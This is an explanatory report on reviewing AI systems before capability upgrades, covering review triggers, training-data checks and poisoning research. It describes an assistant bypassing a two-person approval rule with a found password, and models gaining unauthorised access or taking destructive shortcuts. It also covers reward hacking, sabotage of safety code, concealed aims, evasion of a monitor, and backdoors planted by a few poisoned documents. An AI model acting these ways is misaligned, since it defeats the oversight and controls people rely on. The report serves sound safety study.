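# Reviewing an AI system's data and behaviour before a major capability upgrade

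## What an upgrade inherits from the old system

In a pre-upgrade review, a developer inspects an existing AI system before making it markedly more capable. The upgrade may be a new model, further training of the current one, or new tools and permissions. Each of these leaves much of the old system in place, including training data, stored notes and documents, access rights, and habits from earlier training. Reviewers check what remains for anything that did no harm in the old system but might do harm in the new one.

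### Models and the systems around them

An upgrade can change either the model or the system without changing the other, although people often use the two words interchangeably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference with ChatGPT. GPT-5 is a model, which takes in text, images and audio and produces output. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access, content processing and links to other applications.

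The exact boundary between an AI model and an AI system is less settled. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions of this boundary were inconsistent. They propose that a component belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters, the numbers (mostly called weights) that training adjusts. This includes adapters, which are small sets of extra trained numbers that developers attach to a finished model. The architecture, which fixes how a computer applies the numbers, also belongs to the model. The system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation), document databases, memory stores and tools do not. Sun and colleagues put training data on the model's side of the boundary because it shapes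 the weights directly.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines the system more broadly, including monitoring components and human operators. This definition is more useful for a review because a clerk who approves every payment helps keep the old system safe.

Developers make a model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns general patterns from enormous quantities of text, images or audio. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, software can often do the scoring. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. An agent is a system that pursues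 a goal over many steps. To turn a finished model into an agent, developers add tools, such as a browser or a file store, and scaffolding, the software that connects the tools to the model.

### Three kinds of upgrade

| Upgrade | What changes | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The weights | Instructions, memories, documents, tools, permissions and records of past sessions; often training data as well |
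| Further training of the existing model | Part of what the weights hold | The rest of what the weights hold, and the whole surrounding system |
| New tools or more autonomy | What the model can reach, and how far it goes before a person checks | The weights and their habits, instructions, memories and earlier test results |

With a new model, it would be reasonable to expect the old model's habits to leave with its weights. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, found that some of them stay behind in the records. They had agents work through chains of linked tasks, for example a series of purchases that had to fit together and stay within a budget, and they changed the model partway along the chain. The new model received the full history of its predecessor's reasoning and actions. To measure the effect on a habit, such as how often a model mentions the budget, they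 computed:

shift = (level after the swap − new model's own level) ÷ (old model's level − new model's own level)

A shift of 0 means that the new model's behaviour did not change, and a shift of 1 means that it fully adopted the old model's habit. When a model with 27 billion parameters took over shopping tasks from one with 4 billion, it mentioned the budget and checked its work hardly more often than the smaller model had, and its results also suffered. Stronger models that took over from weaker ones generally did worse than they did with a history of their own, even when both histories contained the same successes and failures. Summarising the old history before handing it over recovered part of the loss. The inherited behaviours were ordinary working habits, and Choi and colleagues do not claim to have proved that they caused the drop in performance. A developer who replaces a model but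 keeps its transcripts may well carry over some of the old model's behaviour.

Stored notes can also cause problems after an upgrade. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested two small open models that each compressed the same 48 invented histories into notes. Each model then answered questions from the other's notes. Compared with a model reading its own notes, accuracy rose by 9.91 percentage points in one direction of the swap and fell by 13.28 in the other. When the models recorded the facts in a fixed format instead, the swap made almost no difference. The study tested only one pair of models, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The more worrying finding for a reviewer is that accuracy can fall without any error appearing, while the service starts and the memory store returns results.

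Instructions can also stay in place after they are no longer needed. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes constraints that the company once needed to avoid worst cases and has since found it can often delete. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists prompts and scaffolding designed for earlier models among the points that need attention with Claude Fable 5.2, one of the company's newer models. A candidate model (the new model under review) can also inherit from other models, because its developer may reuse the predecessor's training data and tasks or train it on another model's outputs (distillation).

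Further training starts from an existing checkpoint, so the upgraded model inherits what the weights already hold, including knowledge, memorised private text, working habits, and possibly a backdoor (a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present). Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that even well-meant fine-tuning for a specialist field can erode a model's safeguards, because it rewards doing the task but not staying safe. Reinforcement learning may strengthen reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark of tool use in which the model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a sibling with additional reinforcement learning, did so at 13.9%. These figures come from one model family under one test protocol.

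Giving a model new tools means its mistakes can have wider effects, even though its weights don't change. Because the weights are the same, this kind of upgrade is easy to approve without much scrutiny. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The old test results also carry over, and they may date from a time when the model could only produce text.

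### Why a harmless flaw can stop being harmless

A latent hazard is a flaw in the data, behaviour or set-up that does no harm until something else changes. To cause harm, the system has to come across the flaw, work out a use for it and act on it successfully. A weak system may fail at any of these steps, in which case its weakness is a safeguard that nobody designed or documented. The upgrade removes this safeguard, so a clean record beforehand is poor evidence that the flaw will stay harmless.

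In a hypothetical example, a small firm has an AI assistant that drafts letters, files invoices and searches the shared folders. Years ago an employee saved the administrator password for the accounts software in a text file in those folders, and everyone has forgotten about it. When a step fails, the assistant usually looks for another way to finish the job without stopping to ask.

A manager asks the assistant to change a supplier's bank details. The accounts software blocks the change because the firm requires two people to approve it. The old model repeats the request, searches the help pages, and finally puts the details in a spreadsheet for someone else to enter. Anyone reading the log would find the assistant clumsy and harmless. It may have opened the password file without connecting it to the task.

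The firm then installs a stronger model and changes nothing else. The same request gets the same refusal. The new model searches the folders for the name of the accounts software, finds the file with the password, logs in as administrator, changes the bank details and reports that the job is done. It has bypassed the two-person rule while trying to help. Deleting the password or correcting the habit beforehand would have prevented this. Testing the new model in an empty practice folder would probably have missed the problem, because the folder would not have contained the password.

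The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models exploit flaws more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in its test environment, visible reward hacking appeared only in models above a certain size. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that the risks grow directly with capability, but this is more a projection of the trend than a measurement of it. Results for coding agents in *SpecBench* (2026) point the other way. It measured the gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest still had one. *EvalSafetyGap* declines to infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

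A review is justified even if this remains unsettled. A stronger model could misbehave less often than its predecessor but do more damage when it does, because it can complete actions that the old one could only start. The assistant in the example has the same habit before and after the upgrade.

### The Ariane 5 failure

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES set up the independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, whose report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

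The software ran in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's attitude and movement. One of its functions aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that a late hold in the countdown would not force a new alignment of 45 minutes or more. This had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the software would be common to both rockets. The board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked.

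During those 40 seconds, the function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which has a much smaller maximum. Ariane 4's values never came near that maximum, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and its value exceeded it. The conversion failed, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason, because it ran identical software. The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened.

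The engineers had analysed the conversions, found seven variables at risk and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that these values either had a physical limit or stayed within a large margin of safety. That reasoning was wrong for horizontal velocity on the new rocket. The board found no sign that anyone had checked it against trajectory data, and the source code did not mention the justification, which hid the assumption from outside reviewers.

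The project missed several chances to catch the error. The partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit against it. The full-flight simulations could have included the real units, as originally planned, but in 1992 the project replaced them with software stand-ins, partly because it considered the units already qualified by equipment-level tests. The board accepted the reasons as technically valid but still judged it risky to treat earlier use on Ariane 4 as proof. ESA acknowledges in *Ariane 501* (1996), its summary of the findings, that the tests were not representative enough. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the real trajectory on a computer and reproduced the failure step by step.

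Much of this applies to an AI upgrade. A part with a good record went into a more powerful machine, but it had earned that record under the old conditions. A function that nobody needed stayed on, much as an unused permission does. The board's remedies also apply. It recommended identifying every hidden assumption, testing under the new conditions, and having outsiders judge the substance of an argument instead of confirming that someone made the checks.

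The comparison works best for the system around a model and badly for the model itself. Reviewers can list the system's files, instructions and permissions one by one, as the engineers listed their seven variables. But AI models learn from data rather than follow hand-written instructions, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, so a habit of working around errors has no line of code that a reviewer could find and correct. Reviewers have to infer the habit from the training data and samples of behaviour, and a change of wording may hide it or bring it out. Unlike a faulty conversion, a learned flaw can also spread to other behaviour. Research from 2025 cited in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that training a model on minor reward hacks led to new kinds of hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. Some models can also tell a test from real use, whereas a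 flight computer behaves the same on the test bench as in the air.

A review therefore combines inspection of what people can read with tests of what they cannot. Its steps, in order, are:

1. Decide whether the planned change calls for a review.
2. Inspect the training data and the tasks used in training.
3. Inspect stored memories, documents and access rights.
4. Read past transcripts and replay them with the candidate model.
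5. Test for hidden or unwanted behaviour.
6. Decide whether to install the upgrade.
7. Record the findings and the reasons for the decision.
8. Repeat the checks once the upgrade is in use.

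## Which changes call for a review

A developer may change an AI system every few days by editing its instructions, swapping in a new checkpoint or connecting another tool. Nobody has time to review every change in full, so developers and lawmakers set triggers, which are conditions that require the developer to review the system again. Triggers are meant to catch changes that leave the evidence from the last review out of date. This is hard to measure directly, so triggers rely on things that are easier to observe: training compute, test scores, elapsed time, new tools or access, and new uses.

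### Training compute and elapsed time

Compute is the easiest of these to count. Developers usually measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, and can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. More compute tends to produce a more capable model. But better training methods produce a more capable model with the same compute, and adding a new tool uses no training compute.

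Until early 2026, an increase in compute was one trigger for a review at Anthropic. According to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company had to make a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after pretraining. Effective compute adjusts for better methods, so a training run that is twice as efficient counts double.

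The time limit was originally three months. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, which can result when reviews are required too often.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force from July 2026 has no compute multiple. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between these reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The policy gives no number for "significantly". Anthropic can therefore consider gains that a compute threshold would miss, but outsiders have little basis for arguing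 that it should have acted sooner.

### Measured capability

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of the twelve developers that had published one at the time. A common element was capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. To apply a threshold, the developer also has to decide when to measure the model's abilities.

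Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has an unusually detailed procedure for this. A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases to a few trusted testers. Later versions go through a screening step first:

1. After a round of post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining), Google compares checkpoints with the last one that had a full assessment. It looks at their origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks.
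2. It may also run lighter, automated versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.
3. It repeats the full assessment if the version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the increase could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the dangerous levels, because a model might otherwise reach those levels before its next full assessment. It makes sense to screen versions this way and save expensive tests for those that need them. But the screen is designed to detect gains in capability, and a model's benchmark scores may barely change if further training weakens its safeguards or teaches it to exploit scoring errors.

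OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. Models at the High level need safeguards before deployment, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. The framework covers new frontier models, major changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model (such as releasing its weights), and incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

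OpenAI was still applying those thresholds on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* and designated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level. It had already paused some work in August, when it thought Astra might qualify but had less evidence. Waiting for proof would have meant continuing to develop the model without the safeguards that the Critical level requires.

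Absolute thresholds become harder to apply as models approach them. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and more subjective. It had already added a relative trigger when it launched Opus 4.5, promising a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Comparing the capabilities of two models is usually easier than judging whether either has reached a loosely defined level.

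OpenAI's leaders later proposed a measure that several companies could share. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, describes a plan that would require a company to prove its safeguards were adequate whenever its models were about to pass a set limit. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity might therefore be a useful trigger for reviews of newly pretrained models, but it would miss many upgrades from later training or better tools.

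### New tools, access and uses

Compute and capability triggers both miss upgrades that don't change the model. If the small firm in the earlier example lets its assistant approve payments as well as file invoices, the firm uses no training compute and the assistant's benchmark scores stay the same.

Some developers treat wider access as a reason for review in itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in isolated environments, practical work by employees, and external use. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Access can still grow within a stage, so the developer needs another rule for new tools and permissions.

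Google normally screens a model after a round of post-training, so connecting an unchanged model to a payment system might not trigger a screening. Google partly makes up for this by testing models with scaffolding and extra computation to anticipate the systems people will build with them. This works only as far as Google guesses those systems correctly.

A new use can also trigger a review. Google requires advance approval for high-risk internal deployments of models at certain capability levels. High-risk deployment includes using a model to build security infrastructure or to automate AI research. Anthropic's risk reports must cover, at a minimum, any model the company deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The same model could fall outside these rules if employees used it only to summarise documents.

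### What counts as a modified model in law

The European Union has separate rules for developers who update their own models and for companies that modify someone else's. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, they give the EU's AI Office a model report when they put a model on the market, and update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds.

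The Code gives examples of what might undermine that justification. Further training, new tools or more computation at the time of use may have changed the model's capabilities, people may be using the model in a materially different way, or a serious incident may have occurred. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed. Google uses a very similar test, which is whether a change could "materially undermine the justification".

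For companies that modify another developer's model, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a compute test. A company takes on a provider's legal duties for the modified model if:

compute used for the modification > one third of the compute used to train the original

If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company would meet this test only if it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP on its modification. Most fine-tuning uses far less. If the company does not know the original figure and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead. The guidelines treat further training by the original developer as part of the same model's life, so the developer must still keep the model report up to date and cannot use this test to skip reviews of smaller updates.

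California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

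SB 53 does not say how large a change must be to count as a substantial modification. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published framework how they decide this, so in practice each large developer sets its own threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its obligations under SB 53 and the EU Code. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to new and substantially modified models. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow the California law closely.

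### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has another way of handling repeated updates to medical software that contains AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed method and the updated device passes the agreed tests.

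Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its manufacturer might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and require every update to reach a minimum detection rate on a fixed set of images. The manufacturer could then release an update that met this standard. Using the program to look for tumours would be a new purpose outside the plan, so the manufacturer would need to go back to the FDA.

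This is stricter than deciding afterwards whether a change was substantial, because the manufacturer sets the pass mark before it has results to defend. The approach would be hard to apply to a new general-purpose model, whose developer cannot list all the abilities training will produce. It could still work for routine changes around a model, such as adding a document source or replacing a search tool. A developer could agree on the tests for these in advance and save full reviews for everything else.

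### Five small updates

All these triggers depend on what the developer compares the new version with. Suppose a developer fully reviews a model and then releases one update a month for five months. Each update multiplies effective compute by 1.4, and the developer's policy requires a new review at a fourfold increase, as Anthropic's once did.

| Update | Increase since the previous release | Increase since the last full review |
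|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 2 | 1.4× | 1.96× |
| 3 | 1.4× | 2.74× |
| 4 | 1.4× | 3.84× |
| 5 | 1.4× | 5.38× |

If the developer compares each update with the previous release, it finds an increase by a factor of 1.4 every time and never does another review. If it compares each update with the last fully reviewed version, it finds that the fifth update has passed the limit, since the combined increase is 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.38. Once reviewed, the fifth version becomes the new baseline. A six-month time limit would also have triggered a review, but only a month after the fifth update.

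Google's framework uses the safer comparison, because its baseline is the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. Under the FDA's guidance on software changes, manufacturers should likewise compare a modified device with the version the agency most recently cleared. Anthropic's current rule for analyses between risk reports is weaker. Its baseline includes any model whose relevant risks the company has analysed in public, and a system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards) can count as such an analysis. If every small update came with a system card, the baseline would move each time. The regular risk reports limit this problem, because the accumulated change should come up for review within six months.

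Only a full review should move the baseline. If a quick automated check could move it too, the developer would be back to comparing each release with the one before.

Some changes can't be measured on a single scale. A developer might let an agent browse the web in January, give it persistent memory in February and allow it to send email in March. Each step could look minor, but together they would let the agent read a malicious instruction on a web page, store it, and act on it weeks later by emailing private files to a stranger. Multiplying the sizes of the individual changes won't reveal this risk, so the developer needs a list of everything that has changed since the last full review, and someone has to consider the whole list at once.

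### Models used only inside the company

Many triggers are tied to a model's public release. The Code requires a model report when a developer puts a model on the EU market, SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to others, and Google's first full assessment is due before external release. But by then, the developer's staff may have been using the model for months, and the model may have had access to the company's code and research systems.

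Anthropic's policy identifies heavy use of AI systems inside major AI companies as the most likely near-term setting for serious sabotage, because the systems might influence how a company trains their successors or tests them for safety. Yet outside testing does not always come before internal use. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer reported that external tests for scheming, situational awareness and offensive cyber skills came before broad internal deployment. Another reported that its external safety tests finished only afterwards.

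The companies have started to close this gap, though unevenly. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automated research, than any model it has already analysed publicly. The model may have been in use for some time before that determination. Anthropic's policy requires external review in two cases: when the public version of a risk report on a "highly capable" model leaves out important information, and when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, calls "highly capable" a very high bar.

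Google requires an approved risk assessment before high-risk internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for AI research or for stealth and situational awareness. For thresholds that concern misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, it requires one only before external deployment, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. OpenAI now requires a safety review before employees can use a model for practical work, and it monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

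Even a review before internal use can come too late. During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would trigger a review during training, before there is a finished model to deploy.

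The law partly covers internal use. Under SB 53, large developers' frameworks must address catastrophic risks from internal use and the decision to use a frontier model extensively inside the company. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, by default every three months. The EU Code calls for lighter tests during development, at points the developer sets using factors such as elapsed time, compute and access. In both cases, the developer still decides what level of change, short of a public release, requires a full review.

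## Inspecting training data and training environments

The material for the next round of training is a natural place to start a review. Some of it is data, which is text that the model learns to predict or imitate, such as web pages, worked answers and transcripts from older models. The rest is training environments, which are tasks with an automatic score. Reviewers can inspect both before training starts, and deleting a bad example is much easier than removing what a model has learned from it.

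### What reviewers look for

One concern is data poisoning, in which someone plants examples so that the model later misbehaves. An outsider can publish web pages containing such examples and hope that a developer collects them. An employee, or an AI system that helps to write training data, can edit a dataset directly. The aim is often a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

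Reviewers also look for accurate text that the developer does not want the model to learn, such as technical knowledge useful for making biological weapons. This too can be a latent hazard, if the current model cannot use the knowledge but a larger successor can.

Most problems with training environments come from the scoring. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes programs that check an answer, for example by running tests, from models that grade it. A program can pass code that exploits a gap in its tests, and a grading model can accept a wrong answer because it sounds confident. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers who train its models on their own tasks, recommends making each task "guess-proof". If a question has four options and only the chosen letter counts, a blind guess earns full marks a quarter of the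 time, and training then reinforces whatever bad reasoning came before it.

A scorer can also reward what the instructions forbid. Suppose the instructions ask the model to repair a program without changing its tests, but the scorer checks only whether the tests pass. A model that rewrites the tests so that they pass gets full marks even though it disobeyed. After many such tasks, it may learn to ignore any instruction that gets in the way of a result. The small firm's assistant did much the same when it got around the two-person rule.

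Text written by earlier models needs separate review because it can pass on the effects of old training methods. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models early in Mythos Preview's training. Those models had learned from still earlier ones in a similar way, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. Anthropic does not generally train its models to make their reasoning look a particular way, but the old incentive may still have an indirect effect.

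### Anthropic's checks on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a small group of customers in April 2026, after its own staff had started using it. The company describes several checks on what went into the model:

1. Before training, it examined the environments for opportunities to hack the reward and for mismatches between prompts and rewards.
2. It ran a separate search for environments that might reward power-seeking.
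3. It filtered the examples for fine-tuning with the same tools that it uses to monitor the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning.
4. It kept public alignment tests out of the training data by searching for canary strings, which are unique markers that test authors put in their files for this purpose.

Reviewers found many faults in the environments, and Anthropic fixed them. But the company had not measured how effective the review was, and it saw concerning behaviour during training that showed some faulty environments had got through. The number of faults fixed is weak evidence of how many remain. A developer could estimate how many remain by hiding environments with known faults among the real ones and counting how many of them the reviewers find.

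A technical error gave the code that calculated rewards access to the model's step-by-step reasoning in about 8% of the episodes (single attempts at a task) in Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. If the reward depends on the reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and leave out anything that would lower its score. Reviewers who rely on that reasoning to spot bad intentions would then have less evidence. The error was limited to office work, a small set of science and engineering problems, and tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

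For the power-seeking search, Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos Preview information about how each environment worked and asked it to score the environment out of 100. The model had to consider whether the task encouraged goals that extend into the wider world, and whether gaining resources, influence or control would help to earn a high reward. Anthropic also told the model not to dismiss an environment just because it was a simulation, since a strategy learned there might carry over into real use.

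No environment scored above 18. Staff reviewed every environment that scored above 5, along with the 0.3% that the automated check had repeatedly failed to process, and found nothing concerning. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic admits it has no precise definition of a suitably narrow task, and the scores came from a version of the model whose training was under review. The scores would be stronger evidence if the same search had flagged environments deliberately built to reward power-seeking.

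Anthropic tested a key component of the monitoring tools it uses to filter fine-tuning data on realistic reward hacks and on datasets that earlier researchers had used to make models misbehave. It reliably detected all of those datasets and about 90% of the hacks. It had trouble with hacks in which the model completed only the scored part of a task, and with a wrong answer stated confidently enough to convince a grader.

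Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite detected hacks to make them less obvious. With one attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack still appeared often enough to count as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model got about 40% of the hacks below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against this monitor. Even so, the test suggests a filter will perform much worse if whoever writes the data can see its output.

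Anthropic runs automatic filters over much of its training data, though not all, and staff regularly spot-check it. The company expects to catch most egregiously harmful fine-tuning examples and any large quantity of suspicious text, but it does not expect data review to help much if someone alters a small part of a dataset after filtering. Data for training monitors usually gets less scrutiny, which is a risk because a monitor trained on poisoned data could miss other problems. In its analysis of whether Mythos Preview might poison its successors' training data, Anthropic rates data review as only a weak safeguard and relies more on the lack of any sign that the model would be inclined to do so.

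A review can also lead a developer to add training material. During early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gained access it should not have had or took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic responded by adding training environments that provoke and penalise this behaviour. These environments do not reward finishing the task, because a model rewarded for both success and good conduct might learn to take the same shortcuts less visibly.

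### OpenAI's proposal for reinforcement learning data

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed similar checks in its guidelines on safety cases for training. The Indian Express reported that the company wanted AI agents and people to review training datasets, and graders to penalise models that exploit their environments. It also wanted automated graders to have no access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, which would rule out the error that Anthropic had found in its own training. 卜 adds in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that agents would find and repair faulty environments. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the plan also includes analysing earlier training runs.

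A developer may have far more environments than people can read, so it makes sense to use agents. But an agent that repairs an environment also changes what the next model will learn, so someone needs to review the repairs too. The guidelines were a first version that OpenAI was still putting into practice. They covered only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to a poisoned web page in pretraining data, for example.

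Two months later OpenAI agreed to let outsiders check some of this work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, four independent organisations can receive training data, source code and checkpoints when their assessments require them. One is Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models might covertly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that a team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company. The claims they will assess include one that OpenAI's training "did not incentivize subversion". Outsiders would struggle to test this claim with only the finished model.

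### When reward hacking spreads

The strongest reason to worry about a model that cheats on programming exercises comes from an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers first gave a pretrained model knowledge of some reward hacks, in one version by continuing its training on documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming environments from Anthropic's production training, which they chose because these hacks worked there. One hack made a program exit early with a signal that the scorer counted as success.

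The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its scores also worsened on tests of unrelated misbehaviour, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project to build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. The resulting detectors were only 65% as effective as those from a normal model. When the researchers asked the model about its goals, in about half of its answers it reasoned privately about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims.

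Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts then made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some agent tasks. If a developer turned such a chatbot into an agent, its good test results would come from conversations rather than agent tasks.

One remedy in the study also helps explain why the mismatch between instructions and rewards matters. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable in this task. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the spread to other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The actions and rewards were much the same, so the difference came from whether the model was breaking a rule. Reviewers therefore need to read the prompt and the scoring code together. Anthropic used inoculation prompting as a backup for Mythos Preview, but in the test of its monitor, one hack went unflagged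 because the prompt had described it as permissible.

The researchers taught the model about the hacks in advance and selected vulnerable environments, so the study does not show that ordinary training usually ends this way. Anthropic reports that small changes to its normal training have not readily produced coherent or subtle misalignment, though it has limited confidence that this holds for Mythos Preview, which is much more capable than the models in those experiments. The effect may also be helpful. In a later experiment, OpenAI found evidence that rewarding beneficial traits in one field, such as health, can improve behaviour in others.

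### How few planted documents are enough

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of documents needed to poison a language model stayed nearly constant as models and their training data grew (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). A few bad documents may therefore be enough to poison a large model, even among billions of good ones.

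In one study, researchers pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionately more data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The researchers wanted to create a harmless backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

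The attack did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, the researchers again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

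This makes random spot checks a poor defence. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word). If documents average 1,000 tokens, the dataset holds about 260 million of them, and roughly one in a million is poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automated filter that checks every document is much more likely to catch the poisoned ones, especially if they contain something as conspicuous as gibberish.

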